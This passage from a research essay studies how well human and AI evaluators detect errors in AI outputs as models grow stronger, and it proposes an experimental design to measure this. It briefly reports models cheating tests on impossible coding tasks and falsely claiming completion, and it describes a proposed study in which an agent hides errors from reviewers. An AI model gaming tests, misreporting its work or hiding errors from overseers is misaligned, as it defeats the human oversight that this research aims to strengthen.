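| Reasoning | Repeating searches without progress | 29 | 48.3% | 37.9% |
| Reasoning | Shallow reflection on results | 40 | 57.5% | 30.0% |
| Reasoning | Omitting or inventing evidence | 71 | 38.0% | 19.7% |
| Tool use | Choosing the wrong tool | 11 | 90.9% | 63.6% |
| Tool use | Wrong or missing search details, irrelevant results | 67 | 59.7% | 59.7% |
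| Tool use | Claims that the sources do not support | 54 | 51.9% | 46.3% |
| Report | Gaps in coverage or digressions | 58 | 43.1% | 39.7% |
| Report | False or unsupported claims and citations | 83 | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| Report | Poor wording | 30 | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| Report | Incoherence | 29 | 65.5% | 55.2% |

GPT-5.3-Codex had the best overall results for tool use (54.5%) and reports (47.5%), and GPT-OSS-120B had the best for reasoning (45.7%). Judges could often recognise a wrong tool from the question and the step. They had to compare the agent's reasoning with what the agent had found to notice omitted or invented evidence, and the best judge succeeded in only 38% of cases.

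The judges neither accepted nor rejected anything, and a tie counted as a failure, so these percentages are not detection rates in the usual sense. A 47% success rate could come from a judge that scores the other 53% of pairs as equal and never prefers the faulty version, or from one that is guessing, preferring the faulty version in 47% of pairs and tying in 6%. Ties must have been common for some judges, since Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning pairs, which is hard to explain by guessing.

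The results also depended on how much the judge had to assess at once. When the judges scored single steps instead of the agent's whole record, success on reasoning faults rose from 37.1% to 55.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 24.1% to 55.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The faults and the judges were the same, so a generator that produces longer records could escape detection more often without making subtler errors.

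No judge was best at everything. GPT-OSS-120B did much better than Claude Opus 4.7 on reasoning faults (45.7% compared with 19.3%) and much worse on tool use (27.3% compared with 53.0%). A single number for evaluator capability, and hence for the capability gap, would not show this difference.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults may differ from the mistakes that strong models make. *REFLECT* examined ordinary runs by research agents to check that its fault categories covered the failures that occur in practice. This supports its choice of faults, but does not show that the planted examples are as subtle as natural ones.

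Planted errors may be less subtle than natural ones because the rest of the output was written without the error and may contradict it. Zhou and colleagues found that a strong model often reasons consistently from an early error, which leaves no contradiction to notice. However, researchers can make planted errors harder to catch than natural ones by selecting those that evaluators miss.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an early comparison from OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model, to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. They asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and to confirm that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average than bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and a human rater had caught.

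This does not show that inserted bugs are harder than natural ones in general, because the natural set contained only bugs that someone had already caught. Suppose half of a model's bugs are obvious and half are hidden, and that any reviewer catches 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the hidden ones. Reviewers catch 50% of all bugs. But 80% of the bugs that a first reviewer catches are obvious, so a second reviewer catches 68% of the bugs in that set. If reviewers catch 55% of inserted bugs, the inserted bugs look harder than the natural set but are easier than the model's bugs as a whole.

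McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted bugs differ considerably from natural ones, and suggest training models to insert more realistic bugs. Their comparison predates today's models by two years, so it is weak evidence of how inserted and natural bugs compare now.

The inserted bugs were still useful for comparing evaluators. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of them than the contractors did, even though the contractors spent about 50 minutes on each example and had a median of five years' Python experience. Larger critics missed fewer bugs than smaller ones. But critics that reported more non-existent bugs also caught more real ones, so a high catch rate may partly come from flagging more readily, as in Backdoor Code.

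### Expert grades for 840 proofs

Expert review avoids artificial errors, but the experts' own accuracy is usually unknown. In Google DeepMind's *IMO-ProofBench*, 14 models each attempted the same 60 proof problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and human experts graded the 840 resulting proofs from 0 to 7. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) assumed these grades were accurate and used them to measure the accuracy of an automatic grader based on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

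The automatic grader received a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. Its average grades for the 14 models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the easier half of the problems and 0.93 on the harder half. It was less reliable on single proofs, where it tended to give too many points. In one case, a model showed that A ≥ B and A ≥ C, then concluded that B ≥ C, and the grader missed the error. The conclusion doesn't follow, since 5 ≥ 2 and 5 ≥ 3, but 2 < 3.

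The automatic grader could also be too harsh. One model's geometric proof differed from the reference solution and left an easily supplied condition out of its main lemma. The human grader gave the proof 6 points, but the automatic grader marked the whole proof wrong. An unusual approach can therefore lower the acceptance rate as well as hide errors, which matters if stronger models are more likely to find solutions that the guidelines did not anticipate.

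Automatic grading was much less accurate without a reference solution. In another test, AI graders sorted 1,000 proofs into four categories of roughly equal size, from incorrect to correct. OpenAI's o3 did best, choosing the same category as the experts for 54.0% of proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 44.3%, but it agreed with human graders about 99% of the time when it only had to compare final answers with a key.

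The 840 proofs come from 14 models that all attempted the same problems, so researchers could compare how often the automatic grader accepts each model's wrong proofs of the same problem. Luong and colleagues pool the models when they compare individual grades. Even if the results were separated by model, an error that fooled both the experts and the automatic grader would count as a correct acceptance. If stronger models make more such errors, the study would underestimate how much detection declines as models get stronger.

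### Researchers reviewing AI work on their own question

Graders of research have no reference proof to check against, but some have already worked on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

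Both reviewers rejected the AI papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the unclear writing, and conclusions that did not follow. In one paper, the agent tested a few signals inside a model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap".

The study assumes that these reviewers were right. They knew the subject unusually well, but they also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems and have published the reviews so that others can check them.

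Two experiments at NeurIPS give some evidence of how reliable expert reviewers are in general. In 2014 and 2021, the conference had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. If each paper has a right decision, one committee must be wrong whenever they disagree, so the average error rate is at least about 12.5%. Reviewers who have worked on the same question for months may do better, but nobody has measured by how much.

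The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it found many of the problems that the human experts later raised. Its accuracy remains unknown because both papers were bad, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have made the same recommendations.

### Errors that survive review

People may rely on flawed AI research if reviewers miss its errors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a plan for AI agents to do a growing share of AI safety research, including assessing whether the next model is safe to use. They argue that the agents' work could look convincing but contain serious errors that human reviewers miss, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. This is an argument about future research, not a measurement of evaluator accuracy.

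They are concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria and that people make systematic errors in judging. One example is deciding what a test of honesty on a small model implies about a much more capable one. They expect people to give agents more of these tasks as the agents improve. Several of their reasons for concern would also apply if people did the research, while others depend on the model.

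| Reason that errors could escape review | Mainly due to | Would it remain if people did the same work? |
|---|---|---|
| People are poor judges of the task | Task | Yes |
| Agents take on tasks that are harder to verify | Task | Yes |
| Nobody can safely wait for a mistake to reveal itself | Task | Yes |
| Training for human approval leaves the errors that people overlook | Model | Partly, as human researchers also seek approval |
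| Agents make mistakes unlike those of people | Model | No |
| Agents share training data and weights, so their errors coincide | Model | Partly, as people share methods and biases |
| The argument is too hard for people to follow | Task or model | Only if no simpler argument exists |
| Reviewers have too much to read | Volume | Only if people wrote as much |

If the task-based reasons are right, reviewers would miss more errors when agents received harder work, even if the agents stopped improving. The model-based reasons imply that, as agents improve, reviewers would also miss more errors in work that agents already do today. Wen and colleagues' experiments with human evaluators support the point about training for approval, although flaws in how they trained their models limit how widely the result applies.

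Bowkis and colleagues also cite recent failures on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. These figures don't measure how often reviewers miss such behavior, and the paper describes many current errors as relatively easy to catch.

Errors that survive review are also harder to catch on average simply because the first review removes more of the easy ones, in human and AI work alike. In the example with obvious and hidden bugs, the first reviewer catches half of the 100 bugs, missing 10 of 50 obvious ones and 40 of 50 hidden ones. A second reviewer catches only 32% of what is left. The drop from 50% to 32% comes entirely from the removal of easy bugs, so hard-to-find errors in reviewed work are not in themselves evidence that the model hides its errors well.

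Some of the follow-up studies that Bowkis and colleagues propose could test their argument. In one, an agent would hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI assistance. The experimenters would know what the errors were, and the agent could choose ones that are hard to find, but they would be deliberate deceptions rather than honest mistakes.

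### What records of everyday use leave out

Companies that use AI have large records of which outputs their reviewers accepted and rejected. These records cover real work and natural errors, but they cannot show whether a decline in detection comes from the tasks or the models.

One reason is that assignments change with the models. Suppose a company used an older model to fix small bugs, and reviewers caught 80% of its errors. The company now uses a newer model to design whole features, and reviewers catch 50%. If the old model never designed a feature and the new one never fixes small bugs, the 30-point drop could come entirely from the tasks or entirely from the model. Some overlap in assignments would help, but reviewers may check the new model's routine work less carefully because they trust it more.

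The company would not know the 80% and 50% figures, because its records contain only the errors that someone found. Thirty recorded errors could mean that reviewers caught 75% of 40 errors or 20% of 150. Errors marked as correct work also make the acceptance rate unreliable.

McAleese and colleagues found such errors in ChatGPT's training data. They ran CriticGPT on answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless" and asked people to review the ones in which it reported a problem. For 24% of these answers, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second annotators gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two groups of answers were different, and a critique can persuade people of a problem that does not exist, so these figures do not measure how many errors the first annotators missed.

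Some missed errors come to light later, when a program fails or a customer complains, but errors from newer models have had less time to surface, which makes reviewers look better at catching them. Suppose two models each made 100 errors and reviewers caught 50 from each. Since then, 30 of the missed errors have surfaced for the model released two years ago, but only five for the model released three months ago. Counting only known errors, reviewers seem to have caught 50 of 80 (63%) for the older model and 50 of 55 (91%) for the newer one. A real decline in detection could look like an improvement until the remaining errors surface.

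A second, independent review can help estimate how many errors the reviewers missed. If two reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors, and m of these are the same, a standard estimate of the total is n₁n₂/m. But this assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. If there are 50 obvious and 50 hidden bugs, and each reviewer finds 50 with 34 in common, the estimate is about 74 instead of 100. This method tends to miss more errors when more of a model's errors are hidden.

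## A study design that could tell the explanations and the shapes apart

Company records omit errors that nobody found, and new models rarely do the same work as old ones. An experiment can avoid both problems because the researchers know which outputs are wrong and choose who judges them. None of the studies described so far has every part such an experiment needs, but most of the parts exist somewhere.

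### Tasks, outside solvers and outputs

The experiment needs tasks whose answers don't depend on anyone's judgment of the output. Programming problems can have tests that neither the generator nor the evaluator sees. In mathematics, a proof assistant (a program that checks every logical step) can establish whether a statement is true. The generator then answers "true" or "false" and argues for that answer in ordinary prose, and the evaluator judges whether the answer is right. For science, researchers can use results from experiments that are finished but unpublished. Tests can still miss a fault, a formal statement can differ from the question it is meant to express, and a generator can reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

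Solvers from outside the study should determine how difficult the tasks are. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) gives official error rates for 339 mathematics questions from Korea's college entrance exam, based on hundreds of thousands of examinees. These rates existed before any model attempted the questions, so new models cannot change them. But Gemini 3 Pro, with extended reasoning, answered 99.4% of the questions correctly, which leaves about two wrong answers to judge. For the strongest generators, researchers would have to find harder tasks and pay their own solvers. The 18 rubrics in *General Scales* (Zhou and colleagues) are a cheaper second measure of difficulty that also does not depend on the models in the study.

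The study needs a separate measure of how hard each task is to check, since a task can be hard to solve and easy to check. A separate group of people could check human-written solutions to the same tasks, with an error planted in some of the solutions. The share of planted errors they catch on each task would show how hard that task is to check, and this measure would not depend on output from any of the study's generators.

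Next, at least eight generators attempt every task until each has produced one correct and one wrong output. If a generator fails a task only 2% of the time, 149 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one wrong output, which is practical for a model. However, the weakest generator may never solve a task that the strongest sometimes fails. In that case, the researchers can use overlapping blocks of tasks, for example one block for generators 1 to 4, another for 3 to 6 and a third for 5 to 8. Generators 3 to 6 link the blocks, but the comparison between the weakest and strongest generators becomes less precise.

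### Who judges what

Each person should see a task only once, because one output may give away the answer when they judge another for the same task. The table shows a rotation that makes this possible for four people, four tasks and four generators (G1 to G4).

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | G1 | G2 | G3 | G4 |
| Person B | G2 | G3 | G4 | G1 |
| Person C | G3 | G4 | G1 | G2 |
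| Person D | G4 | G1 | G2 | G3 |

Every evaluator sees every task and judges outputs from all four generators. A strict evaluator therefore lowers the acceptance rate of all four equally, and a hard task also affects all four.

Half of the outputs from each generator should be wrong, and the evaluators should know this. Otherwise they may become more lenient with strong generators because errors are rare. But the results will then describe people who expect many errors. A second version of the experiment, with 10% wrong outputs, could show how much this expectation affects the results. It would need ten judgments to get one of a wrong output, so it may be practical for only two of the generators.

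Every evaluator gets the same time per output, say 15 minutes, and gives a provisional verdict after five. If evaluators miss strong generators' errors at five minutes but catch them by the end, they were able to find the errors and only needed more time. Evaluators also rate their confidence in each verdict so that the researchers can calculate the AUC.

AI evaluators can judge every output if they see each one in a fresh session, but they may change during the study. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had AI judges score 2,377 student essays under a plan fixed in advance. Twelve judges scored every Portuguese essay. Two judges could agree equally well with human graders about which of these essays were better and still differ by 219 points out of 1,000 in their average scores. Moving to a newer version of the same model shifted scores by up to 133 points, and one provider withdrew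 a judge halfway through. To detect such changes, Sunkavalli had the judges rescore 12 essays at intervals. A study of detection rates could do the same with a fixed set of outputs.

### The regression and its coefficients

For wrong outputs, a suitable model of the detection rate D is

ln(D / (1 − D)) = b₀ + b₁S + b₂T + b₃G + b₄(T × G) + u + v.

S is the evaluator's skill, T the task's difficulty and G the generator's capability, each in standard deviations from the average. The evaluators take a separate skill test beforehand. The random effects u and v allow for tasks that are easier or harder than their measured difficulty suggests, and for evaluators who are better or worse than their measured skill suggests. The coefficients in the table are invented.

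| Coefficient | Value | Situation | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | 0.8 | Everything average | 0.69 |
| b₁ | 0.5 | Evaluator one unit more skilled | 0.79 |
| b₂ | −0.4 | Task one unit harder | 0.60 |
| b₃ | −0.6 | Generator one unit more capable | 0.55 |
| b₄ | −0.2 | Harder task and more capable generator | 0.40 |

In the last row, the detection rate would be 0.45 if b₄ were zero. A negative b₄ means the generator's capability lowers the detection rate more on hard tasks. If task difficulty explained the whole decline, b₃ and b₄ would both be zero.

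The researchers fit the same formula to correct outputs, with the acceptance rate in place of D. Comparing the two fits shows whether evaluators are more lenient toward the stronger generator or worse at telling its wrong outputs from its correct ones. If b₃ is −0.6 for wrong outputs and +0.6 for correct ones, evaluators accept more of its outputs of both kinds. If the values are −0.6 and 0, they miss more errors without accepting more correct outputs. The comparison also distinguishes strict evaluators, who reject more outputs of both kinds, from skilled ones, who reject more wrong outputs and accept more correct ones.

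The interaction, b₄, depends on the scale used to measure detection. When b₄ is zero, one more unit of generator capability lowers detection from 0.69 to 0.55 where errors are fairly hard to catch, but only from 0.95 to 0.91 where they are easy to catch. A plot in percentages would therefore show a larger effect of generator capability on harder tasks, even though the capability coefficient is the same for all tasks.

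A study of generators should include random slopes, which let the effect of capability vary between tasks and between people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of journal papers, compares the correctness of GPT-5.2's reviews with that of the best-rated human reviews. The p-value was 0.046 when the researchers averaged the results for each paper, and below 0.001 in a mixed logistic regression with one random effect per paper. They attribute the smaller p-value to the regression's greater statistical power. But a single random effect per paper can also make the result look too certain if the difference between the AI and the human varies from paper to paper.

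When the blocks of tasks overlap, strong generators get the harder blocks. This is a problem for random effects, which assume that a task's unmeasured difficulty is unrelated to which generators attempted it. Giving every task its own fixed coefficient solves this, because the estimate of b₃ then comes only from comparisons within tasks. The model can then no longer estimate b₂, but it can still estimate b₃ and b₄.

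A simple count gives a similar check. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) uses one to test scores meant to predict a model's errors. Among questions that one model of a pair got right and the other got wrong, it counts how often the erring model has the higher score. A score that reflects only the difficulty shared by both models would be right half the time. A study of evaluators could apply the same check to tasks where both generators made an error and people caught only one. If people caught the weaker generator's error on 90 of 130 such tasks, the generator very probably matters, since chance would give about 65.

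### How graders of essays solved a similar problem

This regression has an ancestor in educational testing, where a student's mark depends on the student, the question and the grader. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, extended the Rasch model to include the grader:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − F_k.

P_k is the probability of a mark of k, B is the examinee's ability, D here is the difficulty of the item, C is the judge's severity, and F_k is how hard it is to get from mark k − 1 to mark k. If the only marks are pass and fail, F_k drops out. An examinee with B = 2 who faces an item with D = 1 and a judge with C = 0.5 then has log odds of 0.5, or a 62% chance of passing.

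Linacre and colleagues applied the model to a certification exam for people who prepare tissue for microscopes, with 287 examinees, 15 items and 15 judges. In the model's estimates, an examinee who scored 25 points came out slightly ahead of one who scored 33 (0.43 compared with 0.41), because the first had stricter judges. They also warn against having one judge mark everyone's answers to one item and another judge mark the next, because a hard item would then be indistinguishable from a strict judge. For the same reason, a study should not give each generator its own evaluators.

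Not every judge has to mark every performance. In the exam, one judge marked each answer, but the judges rotated so that shared examinees and items connected them all. The overlapping blocks of tasks use the same idea.

Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes the model as a logistic regression in which every person and item has its own coefficient. It also states the main assumption that the parts simply add up, which would rule out b₄. However, Thomas Eckes explains in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) how to test for interactions, such as a grader who is harsher with one group of examinees than with another.

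The facets model predicts what mark a judge gives, whereas the regression predicts whether the verdict is right, which requires knowing the correct verdict. A strict judge is usually right about wrong outputs, so the regression needs separate fits for correct and wrong outputs, which essay grading does not. It also makes sense to fit people and AI evaluators separately, as in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, because a task that is hard for one group may be easy for the other.

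### Swapping the style and keeping the error

The coefficient b₃ shows whether stronger generators' errors are harder to catch, but not why. To isolate sophistication, researchers can rewrite a weak model's wrong output in a strong model's style, and a strong model's wrong output in a weak model's style. The detection rates below are invented to show what the result could look like.

| | In the weak model's style | In the strong model's style |
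|---|---|---|
| Weak model's error | 70% | 50% |
| Strong model's error | 55% | 35% |

Detection falls from 70% to 35% between the two originals. Style accounts for 20 of these 35 points and the error itself for 15.

The rewriter has to keep the error unchanged. One wrong answer that Wang prints adds 5, 8 and 28 pictures and gets 31 instead of 41. A rewriter may change the wording and layout, but if the new version gives 41 and then concludes with 31, evaluators may notice this new contradiction instead of the original error. Internal consistency is part of sophistication, so it should be tested separately, with one version that changes only the wording and another that also corrects every slip except the one that makes the answer wrong.

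People have to check the rewrites. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), reviewers found that 93.1% of 320 restyled research ideas kept their scientific substance. A failure rate of about 7% would be a serious problem here, since a rewriter who tries to improve a wrong solution may correct it.

Rewriting can also change verdicts by itself. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) paraphrased text in 285 records of AI failures and had AI judges say where each failure occurred. In a human check of 60 paraphrases, 56 had the same meaning and the other four differed only slightly. For one kind of text, paraphrasing changed 12 of GPT-4.1's verdicts from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. These changes mostly cancelled out, so its accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, a difference that could be due to chance. A style-swapping experiment therefore needs a control that paraphrases outputs in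 their own style.

The design also has to include outputs that evaluators judged correctly. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 72 student solutions in a standard format after an AI judge had scored them at least two points away from the experts' mark. The judge was still at least two points off on 88.9% of them. This suggests that untidy presentation was not the main problem, but the study did not rewrite solutions that the judge had scored accurately, or put tidy solutions into a student's style.

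*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) rewrote 50 genuine gossip articles in the style of serious news. DeepSeek-V3.2 had called five of the originals fake. After the rewrite, it called three of those five real, but it also called three articles fake that it had previously judged correctly, so the total stayed at five. An experiment that selected only the five original errors for rewriting would have missed the three new ones and made style look like the cause of most of the errors.

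Strong and weak models may also make different kinds of error. On 100 engineering problems that every model in *SoM-1K* (2025) got wrong, more than 39% of some models' failures were basic misunderstandings of the problem, compared with 7% or less for two stronger models. If evaluators caught 90% of misunderstandings and 50% of other errors, whichever model made them, they would catch 66% of a model's errors when 40% of those errors were misunderstandings, and 53% when 7% were.

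Matching errors by type removes this difference. Experts can classify errors reliably. In *EngTrace* (2025), three experts sorted 137 wrong answers into categories such as calculation slips and wrong formulas, with a kappa of 0.91. However, a stronger model becomes harder to check partly because it makes fewer obvious kinds of error, so the researchers should report both matched and unmatched comparisons. The matched comparison shows whether errors of the *same* kind are harder to spot in a stronger model's answers, and the unmatched one shows how well evaluators do with the mix of errors each model actually makes.

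### How many judgments and how many hours

To distinguish a detection rate of 0.60 from one of 0.50 with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding the difference) at the usual 5% significance level, each of the two cells needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.10² ≈ 385

wrong outputs. A cell here is one generator and one group of evaluators. Comparing a single cell with a fixed value of 0.50 takes only about 194, and halving the difference to 0.55 and 0.50 raises the number per cell to about 1,560.

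These figures assume that every judgment is independent. Two people who judge the same output tend to agree, and one person's verdicts resemble each other. If k people judge each output and each person judges m wrong outputs per generator, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)r + (m − 1)s,

where r is the correlation between verdicts on the same output and s the correlation between verdicts by the same person. The next table assumes r = 0.20, s = 0.05 and m = 10. The hours are for eight generators, with as many correct outputs as wrong ones and 15 minutes per judgment.

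| People per output | Factor | Judgments of wrong outputs per generator | Different wrong outputs needed | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 558 | 558 | 2,230 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 635 | 318 | 2,540 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 866 | 173 | 3,470 |
| 10 | 3.25 | 1,251 | 125 | 5,010 |

Having more people evaluate each output reduces the number of outputs needed but increases the total hours of evaluation. Two people per output is a reasonable compromise when strong generators' errors are scarce. Extra people can't fully replace extra outputs. In the model that *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) fits to ratings of dialogues, adding annotators averages out differences between people but not differences between dialogues.

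A pilot study should measure r and s. If half of the errors are obvious and half are hidden, and people catch 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the hidden ones, r is 0.36 and the factor for two people rises to 1.81. Because the rotation has everyone judge every generator, a generally careless person affects all generators equally, so s only has to cover differences in how people respond to particular generators.

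A workable plan has 320 tasks and 64 experts. For each task, eight generators each supply one correct and one wrong output, which gives 5,120 outputs. Two experts judge each output, for a total of 10,240 judgments. Each expert judges 160 outputs, all from different tasks, which takes 40 hours at 15 minutes per output. The total is 2,560 hours, and adding a second group of less expert evaluators doubles it. At 50 minutes per output, roughly what McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent on each piece of code, the first group alone would need more than 8,500 hours.

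Even this plan may be too small to estimate the interaction, b₄, well. Detecting that a generator's effect is ten points larger on the harder half of the tasks takes about four times as many judgments as detecting a ten-point effect overall. Using all eight generators reduces the number needed, but b₄ will still be the least certain result. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (2026) reports a similar imbalance, with more than enough items to measure agreement between people but only about 45% power to find small to medium differences between the 12 skills it compared.

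### Testing for a threshold

A study can detect a threshold at equal capability only if it includes generators close to that point on both sides. If the eight generators lie at gaps of −2, −1, −0.5, −0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2, the middle four distinguish between the invented curves in the section on shapes.

| Capability gap | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
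| Line with a kink | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Step | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With 640 judgments of wrong outputs per generator, the standard error of each rate is about 0.025. If the logistic curve is correct, even the best-fitting step between two flat levels misses at least one of the eight rates by 0.15, or six standard errors. A step with a slope on either side would fit much better, so the study could show only that any sudden drop between −0.2 and 0.2 is no larger than about 0.16.

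The study also needs to measure the gaps precisely. A person who solves 25 of 50 test questions has a Rasch ability with a standard error of about 0.28, which is more than the distance from −0.2 to zero. Suppose detection really drops from 0.85 to 0.10 at a gap of zero. About a quarter of the pairs with a measured gap of −0.2 would actually be past the threshold, so their average detection would be about 0.67. At a measured gap of 0.2 it would be about 0.28, so a true step would look like a steep slope. Longer tests reduce this problem, but they are much harder to run with people than with generators, so it is best to group similar people and use each group's average.

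Before collecting data, the researchers should register the three formulas, the capability scale and the rule for choosing between the formulas. They then fit each formula to some of the generators and use it to predict the verdicts on the rest. They choose the formula that gives those verdicts the highest probability, unless the margin is too small to decide under the registered rule. Eight generators are few for this, because the logistic curve and the kinked line have four parameters each. Twelve would be better, with eight for fitting and four for testing. Wang's study shows the risk of using too few. A predictor he chose using eight judge-generator combinations did no better than the AUC on three new judges, and the test was inconclusive.

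If the researchers do not know where a threshold should be, they will look for one between every pair of neighbouring generators. With eight generators, that means seven tests, which would find at least one false threshold 30% of the time if they were independent and each used the 5% level. To correct for this, the researchers can simulate many data sets from the best-fitting smooth curve, search each one for its most convincing break, and count how often that break is as convincing as the one in the real data. Sunkavalli used a similar safeguard when checking whether correcting for judges' severity would reverse the ranking of any of 66 pairs of judges. The largest reversal measured 0.029, but shuffled data could easily produce values up to 0.107, so Sunkavalli reported no effect.

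Individual generators can also depart from the trend for reasons unrelated to capability, such as how their developers trained them. If these departures have a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two neighbouring generators has a standard deviation of 0.07, so a drop of 0.10 between them is weak evidence of a threshold, however many judgments are collected. Averaging four generators on each side of the supposed threshold reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.035. Retraining a small open model several times could show how large these departures are.

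An average curve cannot show whether detection fails suddenly on individual tasks, and 16 verdicts per task on wrong outputs are too few to show it. A smaller add-on could use 20 tasks, with ten wrong outputs and ten correct ones from each generator on every task, for a total of 3,200 judgments. Since nobody may see a task twice, it needs 160 people, each judging 20 outputs in five hours. At an average detection rate of 50%, evaluators would catch either all or none of a generator's ten wrong outputs on a task if failure is sudden, and mostly between three and seven if the decline is gradual.

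### Less expert evaluators and the capability gap

Specialists may still be more capable in their own field than every available generator, so researchers can study a larger gap by using students as evaluators instead. If the specialists and the best generator are both at 2 on the capability scale and the students are at 0, the gap is zero for the specialists and 2 for the students. The students then stand in for specialists evaluating a future generator at 4.

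This works only if the gap alone determines detection. In the regression, with skill and capability in the same units and no interaction, this means b₁ = −b₃. Suppose instead that b₁ is 0.3 and b₃ is −0.6, and that specialists catch 69% of the best generator's errors today. Students, two units less skilled, would catch 55%, but specialists facing a generator two units stronger would catch only 40%. The students' results would therefore overestimate how well specialists will detect the stronger generator's errors. If b₁ were larger than 0.6, they would underestimate it.

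The crossed design can test the assumption within the range it covers. With students at 0, graduates at 1 and specialists at 2, and generators at 1, 2 and 3, three pairings have a gap of 1. If their detection rates clearly differ, the gap alone does not determine them. Wang's 12 combinations were too few for a formal test of this kind.

There are good reasons to expect a difference. A student may miss an error because they don't know a term, which would not be a problem for a specialist even with a much stronger generator. Students may also defer more to a confident answer. And skill at solving problems may not be the right measure of an evaluator. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) adjusted for task difficulty and found that the ability to work well with AI was distinct from the ability to solve problems alone. Checking AI outputs differs from both, but their result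 is a reason to measure evaluators' checking skill directly.

Less expert evaluators are most useful for finding out which features of an output mislead people who cannot solve the task themselves. They also cost less and are easier to recruit in large numbers. AI evaluators of different sizes can cover an even wider range of gaps, but a small model may fail in ways no person would.

### What stays out of reach

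The design works only for tasks whose answers someone can establish. Some of the most important judgments, such as whether a research plan is wise or whether a safety argument covers every danger, have no hidden test and may never have a clear outcome. Tasks with a definite answer may also be easier to judge because they have one, in which case the detection rates would be too high for other tasks. Researchers can compare tasks that are easier and harder to verify, but they will always have to leave out the least verifiable ones.

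The study also can't include generators that don't exist yet. If detection declines smoothly up to a gap of 2, there could still be a threshold at 3, and students can reveal it only if the gap assumption also holds at 3. The researchers can, however, use the students' results to register a forecast of how well specialists will judge the next generation of models, then repeat the experiment with the same tasks when those models arrive. The tasks and their answers would have to stay private until then, because a generator trained on the answers would make too few errors to judge.
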